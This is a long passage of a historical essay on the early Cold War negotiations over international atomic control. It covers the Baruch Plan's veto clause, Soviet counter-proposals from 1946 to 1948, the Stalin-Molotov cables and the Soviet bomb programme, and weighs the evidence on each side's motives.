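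The Soviet Union feared that a war against it could be lawful. A majority could find it guilty of one of the five offences, perhaps on disputed evidence, and authorise force. The United States would lead the attack, since no other member could, and during the transition it might still have atomic bombs. Some prominent Americans were already talking about preventive war. Vyshinsky told the UN General Assembly that the agency could threaten military action on a false charge, and compared this to the landing of foreign armies in Russia after the revolution.

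Soviet delegates denied that they objected to punishment as such. Manuilsky quoted a Soviet statement of April 1948 that Moscow had nothing against severe sanctions, provided the Security Council imposed them under the Charter. That condition limited the concession. Under the Charter, the Council could punish a country like Mexico for building a bomb, but the Soviet Union and the United States, which were the main concern, could veto any punishment of themselves.

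The Korean War soon strengthened Moscow's argument. In June 1950 North Korea invaded the South while the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Security Council over the Chinese seat. With no Soviet veto, the Council recommended that members help South Korea, and twelve days after the fighting began it asked them to put their forces under an American commander. That November the General Assembly claimed the power to recommend force itself whenever a veto blocked the Council. The Council was responding to a real invasion, so Korea is poor evidence that a majority would have invented a pretext. But it is good evidence for the other half of the Soviet fear, that without a Soviet veto the United Nations could quickly authorise a war under American command.

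### Lippmann, Acheson and Wallace on the veto

Several prominent Americans thought Baruch's demand for punishment without a veto was unnecessary. The foreign affairs columnist Walter Lippmann argued that punishing a great power meant going to war with it, whatever the voting rules. Acheson agreed. He thought Baruch's words about swift and sure punishment were dangerous because they added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly lead the Soviet Union to reject it. In his July 1946 letter to Truman, Wallace called the issue irrelevant. He argued that if a country broke the treaty, for example by refusing to admit inspectors, there would be nothing to veto, because the other signatories would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war.

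This follows from how the March plan was supposed to work. If a country seized plants or mined in secret, the others would have perhaps a year's warning and could respond without a UN resolution, by seizing plants themselves, arming, forming an alliance or fighting.

In its first report, the UNAEC's majority observed that a violation might be grave enough to give rise to the right of self-defence, which the Charter allows states to use without waiting for the Security Council. This was a generous reading, because the Charter provides for self-defence against an armed attack, and building a bomb in secret is not one. But governments that held this view already had a way around the veto.

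Cadogan made a related point in 1949, though as a joke at Vyshinsky's expense. He told the UN General Assembly that if he arrived in Moscow as an inspector and asked to see a suspicious site, Vyshinsky would receive him with even more eloquence than usual and then exercise a veto that would certainly be final. A government that controls its own territory can keep inspectors out even if the treaty gives it no veto, and that was as true of Oak Ridge as of a Soviet plant.

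Still, "irrelevant" is too strong. A decision of the Security Council binds every member of the United Nations. If the Council orders an embargo, dozens of countries have a legal duty to stop trading, and without such an order each government has to make up its own mind. The effect of removing the veto would also have varied a good deal with the kind of violation:

| Who breaks the rules, and how | With the veto | Without the veto |
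|---|---|---|
| A small state with no powerful friend | The Council can act | The Council can act |
| A small state that a permanent member protects | Its protector can block action | A majority can act, if it is willing to defy the protector |
| A permanent member, openly building bombs | Others must prepare for war without the Council | Others must prepare for war with the Council's approval |
| A permanent member, in a minor or disputed case | The Council cannot impose a penalty | A majority can find it guilty and authorise penalties |

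Lippmann, Acheson and Wallace were thinking mainly of the third row, in which the Soviet Union openly built an arsenal, and they were right about that case. Nobody would have waited for a vote, and holding one would not have made the war less terrible. The clause would have mattered most in the doubtful cases of the fourth row, almost entirely to Moscow's disadvantage. The United States would have found it hard to gather support for serious measures there without the Council, and a formal verdict would have made that much easier.

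### Why neither side gave way

Baruch would have answered that the second and fourth rows were exactly why he needed the clause. A country that wants a bomb can begin without openly breaking the treaty. It can delay an inspector, quarrel over a licence and protect a friendly country that does the same, and the veto would shield it from punishment at each step. He also reminded the UNAEC that earlier attempts simply to renounce weapons had failed because they lacked guarantees. His argument has some merit, because a treaty whose penalties apply only to weak states gives strong ones little reason to fear being caught early, when pressure short of war might still work.

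He also had a domestic reason. The Senate would have to approve any treaty by a two-thirds vote, and a promise of certain punishment made it easier to tell senators that the United States was getting something in return for its bombs. Yet the Senate did not want to abandon the veto altogether. In June 1948 it passed a resolution, named after Senator Arthur Vandenberg, that favoured removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes and the admission of new members, but not from the use of force. American politicians understood why a great power might want to keep that veto.

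The precedent probably mattered to the Soviet Union as much as the clause itself. Baruch wanted an exception to the veto only for atomic energy, but a majority that could set the veto aside for one grave danger could do so for others. Smaller countries had disliked the veto since 1945, and in 1947 the Assembly set up an interim committee to work between sessions, partly because the Council was so often blocked. Moscow could not win votes in the Assembly, so it had good reason to defend the veto, which let it block majorities in the Council.

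Dropping the no-veto clause would not have been enough to win Soviet agreement. By 1947 Moscow had accepted majority decisions in the daily work of a control commission, but it still refused international ownership and wide powers of search. Acheson's complaint that the penalties would wreck the plan therefore overstates their importance. Baruch's insistence on the clause did make the veto the centre of the public argument for the first six months. That suited Gromyko well, since he could defend a rule that the United States had helped to write only a year earlier.

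## The Soviet counter-proposals and whom they would have favoured

Between June 1946 and the autumn of 1948, Soviet delegates made several proposals, most of which accepted a little more international control than the one before. All but the last would have required the United States to give up its bombs before any control began. Moscow had objected to Baruch's plan because of what each side would hold if the process stopped partway, and its own proposals can be judged the same way.

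### A ban within three months

*Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, which Gromyko (1946) presented on 19 June, would commit governments never to use, make or store atomic weapons. They would destroy all finished and unfinished weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and within six months they would pass laws to punish violators severely. The treaty would have no end date. It would take effect once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories, including all five permanent members, had ratified it.

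Under these deadlines the United States, the only country with bombs, would have had to destroy them three months before any government had to make building them a crime. The draft also did not provide for inspectors. In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation during the negotiations, calls this American disarmament without anything in return, since each government would have policed itself.

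The lack of inspectors was a risk for Moscow too, because nobody would have checked that the Americans destroyed their bombs. Goldschmidt thinks the stockpile was too small for Washington to hide a significant number. But even two or three hidden bombs would have mattered a great deal against a country that had none.

Gromyko dealt with control in a companion paper, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (Gromyko, 1946). He wanted the UNAEC to set up two committees, one for exchanging scientific information and one for preventing harmful uses of atomic energy. The second would draft the ban and then study methods of control and sanctions. The Soviet proposals therefore set a deadline for the ban but left control for a committee to study, whereas Baruch's plan gave a detailed scheme of control but no date for disarmament.

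The UNAEC was already leaning towards Baruch's proposals. At the same meeting, six delegations announced that their governments approved of them, according to the Soviet press report that Smith passed on from Moscow.

### Poison gas and sanctions

Gromyko defended his draft in committee on 26 July by pointing out that countries had already agreed to ban poison gas. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report of that month, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteria, but that all the major states had gone on with their research and had held large stocks during the war.

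The ban on gas was a poor precedent for a treaty without inspectors. Most armies in the Second World War did not use gas, probably in large part because each side feared the other's stocks. Gromyko's treaty would have destroyed every declared bomb, so a country that secretly kept or built a few would have had no retaliation in kind to fear.

The American delegation's first reaction was fairly mild. According to the same report, the delegation saw no difference of principle between the two plans and thought the UNAEC might well agree on outlawing the bomb before anything else. The two sides disagreed over whether to ban the bomb in a separate treaty, without a workable system of control.

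On 26 July Gromyko still said that nations would punish violators within their own borders. According to the Ashburton Guardian, he said five days later that Moscow had been misinterpreted as wanting only national punishment, and that the Security Council could also act and impose sanctions if necessary. This was a small change, since Moscow would still have had its veto in the Council.

Gromyko also complained that no country had the right to say "either accept our plan or we will refuse to conclude the convention". This was a fair description of the American position, but his own was much the same, since he would not agree to a system of control until other countries accepted his ban.

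### Molotov brings in the armies

Molotov's speech of 29 October 1946, which Stalin had approved by cable, is best known for attacking the American monopoly. Molotov told the UN General Assembly's *Forty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1946) that nobody could keep science "under lock and key", and that one side's atomic bombs might be met with atomic bombs "and something else" from the other. Like Gromyko, he put the ban before control, arguing that a ban would create the right conditions for a useful discussion of control.

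He called it an illusion to expect the bomb to be decisive in war, and noted that nobody had yet used it against troops. If he meant this, the Soviet Union could safely have let the Americans keep a few bombs while a control system was being built. His insistence on destroying them first suggests that Moscow took them more seriously than he admitted.

The new element was a general reduction of armaments. Novikov (1946) sent the Assembly's president a four-point text, *Request from the Delegation of the U.S.S.R*, which called for all countries to reduce their arms, made a ban on the military use of atomic energy the first aim, and left the Security Council to carry this out. In principle this answered an important Western worry, because the Americans valued the bomb largely as a counterweight to the Red Army. But the text gave no figures or dates and did not mention inspection.

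In the same speech, Molotov pressed an earlier Soviet proposal that would have required UN members to report their forces abroad, except those in former enemy territory. The exception covered Germany, Austria, Hungary and Romania, where the Soviet Union kept much of its army in Europe. It also covered American and British occupation forces, but those two countries had troops and bases across much of the rest of the world and would have had more to report.

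Warren Austin, the American delegate, replied the next day. According to the press report *Armaments Reduction Supported*, he endorsed the call for disarmament but asked for effective safeguards. On 14 December the Assembly passed a resolution that both sides could support. It asked the Security Council to speed up work on treaties for a system of control and inspection, which were to include a ban on atomic weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

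Gromyko cited this resolution for years as proof that the ban was urgent and that control belonged under the Security Council. The resolution supports both points, but it does not support putting the ban first, because it places the ban inside the treaties that would create the control system.

### Inspectors for declared plants

In February 1947 Gromyko told the UN Security Council that eight months had been lost. He said the ban should be signed without waiting for work on control, which could continue afterwards. He also proposed that inspection of all existing plants making nuclear fuel begin as soon as the relevant treaty or treaties took effect.

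This was a clever proposal, because nearly all those plants were American. Other delegates asked to set up the control agency before inspection began and to inspect mines at the same time as plants. Gromyko later reminded the UN Security Council that he had accepted both changes. The second was a real concession, since it would have brought inspectors to Soviet mines as early as to Oak Ridge and Hanford.

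The proposals of 11 June 1947 were the most detailed that Moscow made while the Americans had their monopoly. They would have set up an International Control Commission with the same member states as the UNAEC and an international staff of inspectors. The inspectors could:

- enter any mine, plant or store of atomic materials;
- check the accounts, and weigh and analyse the materials;
- demand information and explanations from governments;
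- investigate further if they suspected a violation.

The Commission could also set technical rules for plants and run its own laboratories for peaceful research. It could only recommend penalties, which the Security Council would decide on. Nations would keep their plants and could do any peaceful research.

A year earlier Gromyko had offered no inspectors. Under the new plan, inspectors would have had a right to enter Soviet mines and plants and check their books. Time was too dismissive when it called the plan "cut from old cloth". Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris the next day that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. As he put it, the Russians were offering to lift the iron curtain far enough for periodic visits if the Americans lifted their curtain of atomic secrecy.

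The proposals still had serious limits. Moscow ruled out permanent inspectors and routine searches for undeclared plants, and it insisted that the ban be in force, not just signed, before governments concluded the treaty on control. The United States would therefore have had to disarm while the inspectors' powers were still under negotiation.

### Why the UNAEC stopped work

The UNAEC rejected these proposals on 5 April 1948 by nine votes to two. Goldschmidt had helped write the joint statement against them by experts from Canada, China, France and Britain. The experts objected that the Soviet scheme could not stop countries from diverting material, could not find secret plants and had no prompt means of enforcement. Even this "feeble scheme of control" would start only after every country had banned and destroyed its bombs. They thought it unrealistic to expect any nation to give up atomic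 weapons without an assurance that all others would be prevented from making them.

Goldschmidt later doubted the experts' judgement. By 1986, he pointed out, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty although several other states kept their bombs, which the experts had called unrealistic. The comparison is not quite fair to the experts, because those countries had no nuclear weapons to give up and many were protected by an ally that did, whereas the United States in 1948 would have been giving up the weapon that protected its allies. His stronger argument is that the majority had become too attached to international ownership to see what periodic inspection could do. He did not think that either the United States or the Soviet Union would have renounced the bomb in 1948, but talks on the Soviet plan might have led to an early treaty limiting both to small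 arsenals.

On 17 May, after more than 200 meetings, the UNAEC reported that it could do nothing more at its own level. Its third report gave two main reasons. The Soviet Union had refused even the controls that the majority considered technically essential, and it had refused the "participation in the world community required of all nations", a phrase from the report that a delegate later quoted to the Assembly. By this the majority meant accepting an agency with real authority inside each country. The majority concluded that agreement on atomic control depended on cooperation in wider matters of policy, which a commission of atomic specialists could not bring about.

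Gromyko answered in the UN Security Council on 16 June. He argued that governments had to decide what they were controlling before they set up controls, and that the only sensible purpose was to enforce a ban. But Baruch's plan had the same declared purpose, and governments can agree on that purpose without carrying out the ban before the controls are ready.

He had a better reply to the objection that a country might break the ban. Countries could break any treaty, he said, yet they still signed them. But cheating does far more damage under some treaties than others. When a country gains some money by breaking a trade agreement, the other side can retaliate, but a country that secretly built the world's only atomic bombs could threaten its neighbours before they had time to respond.

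Gromyko also argued that atomic weapons were weapons of aggression, made for destroying cities, so nobody could justify keeping them for defence. Western governments, however, were relying on the threat to Soviet cities to deter an invasion of Western Europe. Many people objected to that policy on moral grounds, but its purpose was defensive, and a ban would have ended it.

### Two treaties on the same day

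In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet position on timing changed. Vyshinsky first proposed, on 25 September, that the five permanent members of the Security Council should cut their land, sea and air forces by a third within a year. The Assembly would also recommend a ban on atomic weapons, and a body under the Security Council would supervise both the cuts and the ban.

Unlike Molotov, Vyshinsky specified the size of the cut, one third, and a date. Because the cut was the same percentage for each country, it would have preserved the existing ratio of forces. The Soviet Union had about 2.9 million men under arms in 1948, according to the figure Nikita Khrushchev published twelve years later, and the United States had about 1.4 million. A one-third cut would have left about 1.9 million and just under 1 million, still roughly two to one, and the United States would also have lost its atomic bombs.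 The Soviet figure was secret in 1948, so other governments could not have worked out what a third of it was.

Moscow's second and more important proposal at that session called for two treaties, one banning atomic weapons and the other on control. Governments would sign both together, and both would take effect on the same day. Ristić, the Yugoslav delegate, praised the proposal as logical and simple at the UN General Assembly's *Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1948).

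The offer met one of the main Western complaints of the previous two years. A speaker in the political committee of the UN General Assembly had said that prohibition and control must be enforced simultaneously, rather than prohibition first. But he had also found the Soviet control plan inadequate, and Moscow had not improved it. Inspectors would still normally visit only declared plants, nations would own those plants, and the veto would apply to punishment. It is also uncertain how firm the change was, since the directive on quotas that Moscow approved that November still told its delegates to keep returning to the ban.

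General McNaughton of Canada thought the proposal oversimplified a hard problem, because control had to cover every stage of production. A treaty can take effect on a single day, and destroying a few dozen bombs takes weeks or months, but it takes much longer to recruit inspectors, check years of records and search a large country for hidden plants.

### What each side would have held halfway

| Proposal, and the point of failure | United States | Soviet Union |
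|---|---|---|
| June 1946: bombs destroyed, talks on control collapse | No bombs, but it keeps its plants, fissile material and experienced staff | Keeps its army and its secret atomic programme |
| June 1947: bombs destroyed, inspection breaks down after a few visits | The same, and inspectors have seen its plants | The same, and inspectors have seen whatever it declared |
| Autumn 1948: both treaties in force, inspectors still at an early stage | No bombs once the deadline has passed | Keeps its army, and perhaps an undeclared plant close to producing a bomb |

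All three proposals in the table would have favoured the Soviet Union in the short term, because it would have kept its army after the United States had lost its bombs. The one-third cut would not have changed this.

The United States would still have had a large advantage in reserve. The draft of 1946 banned weapons but did not mention reactors or plutonium, so both countries could have gone on making plutonium, and the Americans were years ahead. If the agreement had collapsed, they could probably have built new bombs within months. Those months would have been dangerous for Western Europe, but the draft would not have left the United States permanently behind, contrary to what American officials sometimes implied.

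The Soviet programme would have gained from the same gap in the draft convention. The first Soviet reactor, a small experimental one, started up in late December 1946, days before the vote on Baruch's report, and nobody at the UNAEC knew about it. The convention would have allowed this reactor and the larger ones that followed until somebody began to make a weapon from the plutonium.

By 1948 the danger to the United States was greater, because the Soviet programme had advanced. If both treaties had taken effect on 1 January 1949, with the original draft's three-month deadline, the American bombs would have been gone by the end of March. The Soviet Union had been running its first production reactor since June 1948, and it tested a bomb in August 1949. If it had kept the reactor secret and stayed on the same schedule, it could have had the world's only atomic bomb five months after the Americans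 destroyed theirs. Inspectors might have found the reactor in time, but under the Soviet rules they would have needed grounds for suspicion before they could look for it.

The Soviet counter-proposals do not prove that Moscow planned to cheat, just as Baruch's plan does not prove that Washington planned to keep its bombs. Soviet delegates were still right to ask what would happen if Washington kept them, and it was just as reasonable to ask what would happen if Moscow cheated.

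Neither government proposed to trade smaller concessions step by step. The Assembly rejected the Soviet draft in November 1948 and asked the six sponsoring powers (the five permanent members and Canada) to consult on whether there was any basis for agreement. According to the US State Department, when the Soviet Union brought its draft back to the UNAEC in 1949, a committee adopted a Chinese resolution setting it aside because the Assembly had already rejected it. That autumn, after the Soviet atomic test, a speaker in the UN General Assembly still objected that Moscow wanted a ban "without effective means of enforcing" it.

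## What Soviet records show about Moscow's motives

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Soviet diplomats therefore spent the entire negotiation demanding a ban on a weapon that their own government was trying to make. Moscow may still have believed its charge that international control would entrench American dominance. Soviet records contain some evidence that it did, and some that it also found the charge useful as propaganda.

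### The bomb programme, 1945 to 1949

Soviet physicists had studied the possibility of an atomic bomb before the war reached them. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive material, according to the Nuclear Museum's interview with Holloway. The physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics and correctly guessed that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet project, according to The New York Review of Books. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible.

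The Soviet project stayed small until Hiroshima. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put Beria in charge of a special committee with sweeping powers over labour and materials. The programme and the talks on international control then ran side by side:

| Date | Bomb programme | International control |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Stalin orders the crash programme | No American proposal exists |
| January 1946 | Stalin receives Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, on the 25th | The General Assembly creates the UNAEC on the 24th |
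| December 1946 | The first experimental reactor starts up | The UNAEC adopts Baruch's proposals |
| June 1948 | The first production reactor starts up | The Soviet Union vetoes approval of the majority plan |
| August 1949 | The first bomb test, on the 29th | The UNAEC has already voted, on 29 July, to suspend its work |

Stalin met Kurchatov a day after the vote in London, probably by coincidence. The date of the meeting comes from *Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book of that name. Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a grand scale and promised him generous support, so the new commission had plainly not made Stalin more cautious.

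The Soviet bomb programme was a huge burden for a country wrecked by war. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that it cost more in absolute terms than the American project. In 1946 the programme was struggling with both its first reactor and the large-scale separation of uranium, and its managers wanted any technical detail they could get. The secret police arranged a Russian translation of the Smyth Report, the American government's account of its bomb project, and had 30,000 copies printed. Soviet readers compared two American editions and found that the second left out a reference to an unforeseen "poisoning" of the Hanford reactors, in which a by-product of the chain reaction stopped the reaction. The deletion showed them which problem the Americans wanted to hide. Because it needed such information, the Soviet government had a reason to keep the UNAEC talks going whether or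 not it wanted a treaty.

These dates show that Stalin cannot have decided to build a bomb because of Baruch's stages, inspectors or attack on the veto, all of which came later. But the dates do not prove that he would have refused every possible bargain. Governments sometimes start a weapons programme as insurance and later give it up, as Sweden did in the 1960s. To find out whether Stalin might have done the same, historians need evidence of what he and his officials thought during the talks.

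### Molotov's fifth point

The best evidence of this kind became public in 2020, when the Wilson Center released cables from Stalin's personal papers that the historian Sergey Radchenko had obtained. In the autumn of 1946 Stalin was on holiday in Sochi and Molotov was in New York for the General Assembly, so they had to put in writing some of what they would normally have settled in conversation. Stalin signed his cables with the cover name Druzhkov.

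Molotov's speeches that autumn show what Moscow wanted foreigners to hear. The cables are better evidence of motive because the two men wrote them in cipher and were not trying to impress foreigners. However, the cables mostly deal with tactics, and if the two men agreed on their aims, they may never have put those aims in writing.

Two days before his speech of 29 October, Molotov sent Stalin the four points on disarmament with which he meant to end it (Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 97-98, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*). He added that he would speak about the veto, the bomb and armaments along the lines they had already discussed in person. The cable does not record that discussion, which may well have covered the questions about motive that the cables leave open.

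By 7 November, Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* was complaining that the American delegate and the American press were "bombarding" the Soviet proposals because they contained nothing about international control, which the Americans saw as the main advantage of their own plan. He suggested adding a fifth point that called for permanent international control within the system of the Security Council, with special inspection bodies to enforce both the reduction of armaments and the atomic ban.

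The only reason he gave for the change was American criticism. He also told Stalin that if the Assembly adopted the point, Moscow would have to submit more specific proposals to the Security Council. The Soviet government was therefore about to endorse inspection before it had decided what inspectors would do, which helps explain why its delegates answered questions about it so badly the following spring.

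### Stalin's changes

Stalin agreed on 9 November but wanted to separate the two kinds of control. Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, wrote that control of an atomic ban "can and should be constant", but that control of arms reductions should end once countries had made the cuts, because it would then be unnecessary and "not to our advantage". In the other English version, Stalin (1946), in *Telegram of the President of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, which comes from a different archive copy, the last phrase is "not favourable for us".

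In both versions, that phrase applies only to ordinary armaments, so it is not proof that Stalin was insincere about atomic inspection. He did not explain it, but he probably did not want foreigners counting the Red Army indefinitely.

Stalin's remark about atomic control is more surprising. He endorsed permanent control when writing in secret to his closest colleague in foreign affairs, though he could easily have called it a concession to be withdrawn later. This is some evidence against the view that every Soviet statement in favour of control was a lie. It is weak evidence that he would have let inspectors into Beria's plants, because neither man had defined control, and the inspectors would have worked under a Council in which Moscow had a veto. The Soviet Union also wanted the ban to come first, so the inspectors would have started by watching the Americans.

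The rest of the cable is about presentation. Stalin preferred not to submit a separate Soviet proposal on inspection. He wanted Molotov to accept the American one as an addition to his own text, so that the combined document could pass as a "Russian-American proposal". That would have deprived the Americans of their best argument and given Moscow a share of the credit. Stalin also regarded the instructions on using the veto as an internal matter, and wanted speeches to stress that the Soviet Union had never misused the veto.

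On 20 November Dekanozov (1946), a deputy foreign minister, reported from Moscow that Ambassador Smith wanted to see Stalin. Smith hoped to tell Stalin about his conversations with Truman and take back Stalin's views on atomic control, to which he said Truman attached great importance. Dekanozov told him that Stalin was on holiday. Smith cannot have expected much from a meeting, because the day before he had sent Washington a letter, quoted by the Department of Energy, that referred to the Soviet Union's "own gigantic atomic research project".

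Molotov meanwhile redrafted the fifth point to provide for two commissions, one for armaments and one for the atomic ban. The first would operate only until the cuts were complete. Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Cde. Druzhkov [Stalin]* then warned that this wording revealed that the commission was temporary and would make the Soviet position easier to criticise. He proposed leaving the words out and raising the matter later in the Security Council. Stalin agreed the next day.

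In this case the cables show Soviet leaders deliberately hiding a term of their own proposal. That is a reason not to treat the wording of Soviet proposals as a full account of what Moscow wanted, although the hidden term did not concern atomic energy and diplomats of many countries hold back awkward details.

The last of Stalin's replies, on 3 December, dealt with an American draft resolution on disarmament. Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2209, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov* accepted the draft as a basis but disliked a clause that made arms reductions depend on international treaties. He thought governments could use the clause to delay by pointing out that nobody had yet worked out and signed the treaties. Soviet delegates publicly made almost the same complaint about the American promise to give up the bomb, which also depended on an agreement that did not exist. Stalin told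 Molotov that he need not insist on the point, but he raised it privately and without prompting from the press, which suggests that the fear of endless postponement was real.

In the same cable, Stalin advised against an amendment that would have set a deadline for countries to report on their armed forces. He wrote that it was "too transparent", that other delegations would expose and defeat it, and that there was no point in handing "the partners an easy victory". He did not say what goal he thought the amendment revealed, but the most likely one was to make the United States and Britain disclose their troops abroad, which Molotov had been trying to do for weeks.

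According to Holloway's Wilson Center guide to the cables, the resolution of 14 December used most of the language Molotov had proposed, including a more urgent call for the Security Council to deal with atomic weapons.

Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny Washington any political benefit from the monopoly, so it made sense to attack the Baruch Plan and offer a coherent alternative. The cables support this well, but they give much less evidence of whether the two men believed that the plan would entrench the American lead, because Stalin does not discuss the question in his replies. Nor does he mention the Soviet bomb programme, though it was one of his most urgent projects. He may have thought both matters too obvious to discuss, or too secret even for enciphered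 cables.

In mid-December Gromyko (1946), in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, sent Moscow the conclusions that Baruch wanted in the UNAEC's first report. They included an assurance that the international authority would interfere as little as possible in the economic plans of individual countries. Three months later Gromyko attacked the plan for allowing such interference. He had read the assurance, so he either did not believe it or found it convenient to ignore. He sent the text without comment, so we cannot tell from the telegram which was true.

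### Skobeltsyn's advice

Skobeltsyn, the delegation's physicist, was more candid about the American plan. He privately judged that the control agency would be "in reality, probably… American", in the wording that Zaidi and Dafoe quote from Holloway's book.

On 12 October Skobeltsyn wrote to Molotov, the foreign minister, and Beria, the head of the bomb programme, to criticise the way Moscow was negotiating. He thought the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and should take a more active part in the UNAEC. He argued that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification and control. He was recommending a more favourable attitude to control even to Beria, who had the most to hide from inspectors.

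An adviser's memorandum is useful because advisers have to explain things that ministers can leave unsaid. Skobeltsyn understood the physics and was trying to improve Soviet policy, so he had little reason to use slogans in a private paper. But no Soviet official in 1946 could safely have written that an American plan was fair, and warning about American control was a good way to protect himself while recommending a change. His papers are fairly strong evidence that the suspicion existed among informed people in Moscow, but weaker evidence that Stalin shared it.

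The letter's influence is also hard to judge. Sixteen days after Skobeltsyn sent it, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and Holloway presumes that the timing was not a coincidence. However, two weeks after Skobeltsyn wrote to him, Molotov drafted his four points, which did not mention control. When he added the fifth, he cited the American press, not his own adviser. The letter may have persuaded Stalin before it persuaded Molotov, or both men may have reacted mainly to bad publicity.

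Skobeltsyn's two opinions are consistent. If the authority was going to be under American control, Moscow needed a convincing reason to reject it, and opposing all control would not have been one. His advice would have made sense to a government that wanted a different treaty or to one that wanted no treaty.

The November 1948 directive on quotas warned Soviet officials in private that a control body would become an American and British tool. Like his remark about American control, this suggests that the objection was sincere. By then it was the official line, and officials may have repeated it out of habit. But they were also using it to choose a policy, and people are less likely to do that with an argument they consider false.

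### What Sobolev told Lindsay

A private conversation in New York suggests that Moscow objected to outside control as well as to the American lead. In October 1946 Arkady Sobolev, a Soviet diplomat then a senior UN official, talked to Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides. According to the Department of Energy, Sobolev said the Soviet Union was not interested in Baruch's proposals and wanted freedom to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside".

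Opposing all outside control was different from objecting that it would entrench American dominance. An early American concession might have changed Moscow's mind if it feared only that the United States would keep its bombs, but if it wanted no outside control at all, it would have objected to inspectors even after the United States had given up its last bomb. Lindsay took the second view, telling Baruch that stopping bomb production would in no way lead the Russians to accept "any form of international inspection and control".

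Lindsay's conclusion mattered because Wallace and others were urging Washington to make the Soviet Union a better offer. But he based this broad conclusion on one conversation, and Sobolev's words are known only from the memorandum Lindsay wrote as an American already working for Baruch. Sobolev's UN post gave him no authority to state Soviet policy, though he may have known it well or have wanted to send Baruch a message. Within three weeks, Stalin had approved a proposal for international inspection bodies. On paper, then, Lindsay was wrong about "any form" of inspection. He was right about the kind Baruch wanted, with access to undeclared sites and an agency that owned the plants, which Moscow never accepted.

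### Suspicion and the decision to build

If Soviet leaders really distrusted the United States, they had reason both to build a bomb and to reject the Baruch Plan. In an interview for American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway argues that Stalin and the leadership basically saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union. They had some grounds for distrust. Their allies had kept the project from them throughout the war, and when Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin in July 1945, he did not call it atomic. A leader who distrusted the Americans for these reasons would have wanted his own bomb quickly. He would also have doubted that they would hand theirs to an international body, and expected them to dominate that body if they did.

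The bomb programme is therefore poor evidence that the Soviet charge was insincere. Stalin had a reason to build a bomb whether or not he expected the Americans to give up theirs. If they kept their bombs, he needed his own to end the monopoly. If they gave them up, a secret Soviet bomb would be the only one in the world, or would at least protect against any the Americans had hidden.

The bomb programme is only weak evidence that Stalin believed the charge, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a historian starts by thinking it equally likely that Stalin believed the charge and that he merely used it. Suppose also that Stalin was 95 per cent likely to build the bomb if he believed the charge and 90 per cent likely if he didn't. The programme then raises the probability that he believed it from 50 per cent to only about 51. The 1948 directive is stronger evidence. If sincere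 officials were twice as likely as cynical ones to put its warning about an American tool in a secret document, the probability rises further, to about 68 per cent. It would rise less for a historian who thinks Soviet officials repeated the official line even among themselves.

Looking back after forty years, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". On this account, Stalin believed the central Soviet charge that the Americans meant to keep theirs.

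Gromyko's recollection can show what an insider came to believe, but it was written too long afterwards to replace a record from the time. Holloway takes it from a book that Gromyko's son Anatoly published in 2009, twenty years after his father's death. In 1946 Gromyko was a thirty-seven-year-old diplomat who carried out policy and was outside Stalin's inner circle, and he did not cite a conversation in which Stalin told him any of this. One reason to believe him is that the recollection does not help his reputation. He had spent two years at the UNAEC demanding that all countries renounce atomic weapons, and he later admitted that his own government would not have done so.

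If Gromyko was right, Moscow was proposing a treaty that Stalin did not intend to keep, at least not if it meant giving up his bomb. The Soviet draft convention did not ban making plutonium, so he would not have had to choose between the treaty and the bomb until he had enough plutonium to build one. He could also be fairly confident that he would never face that choice, because the treaty required the Americans to disarm first and he did not expect them to agree.

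## Whether American officials meant to keep the advantage

Gromyko recalled that Stalin was sure Truman would not give up atomic weapons. American papers, many of them secret at the time, help to test that judgement, but the Soviet charge combined three claims that need separate answers. The first is that the Americans designed their plan to preserve the monopoly. The second is that, whatever the designers had wanted, the officials in charge would accept control only on terms that kept the United States ahead. The third is that the plan would have prolonged the monopoly even if everyone in Washington had been sincere.

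### What the designers wanted

Oppenheimer, who supplied the central idea of the March 1946 report, explained its aims in *International Control of Atomic Energy* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1948). He recalled that in the summer of 1945 the scientists and officials who knew about the bomb hoped it could change how the great powers dealt with one another. Atomic energy was a new field with an international scientific tradition and no established national industries to protect. If countries learned to work openly together there, they might do the same elsewhere. He acknowledged that this would require the Soviet Union to reverse its policy, a much sharper change than any required of the United States.

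Oppenheimer had been blunter in private. After a talk at Baruch's home on 5 April 1946, Hancock noted in his *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer thought the proposed control system "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system". Oppenheimer wanted to make an honourable proposal and so find out whether Moscow had the will to cooperate.

Oppenheimer probably hoped the offer would change the Soviet Union and knew that it might not, though a suspicious reader could conclude that he wrote the plan to be refused. Stalin had good reason to feel threatened by a plan that could work only if his country became more open. But that complaint is different from the charge that the Americans wanted to keep their bombs, which Oppenheimer's plan would eventually have taken away.

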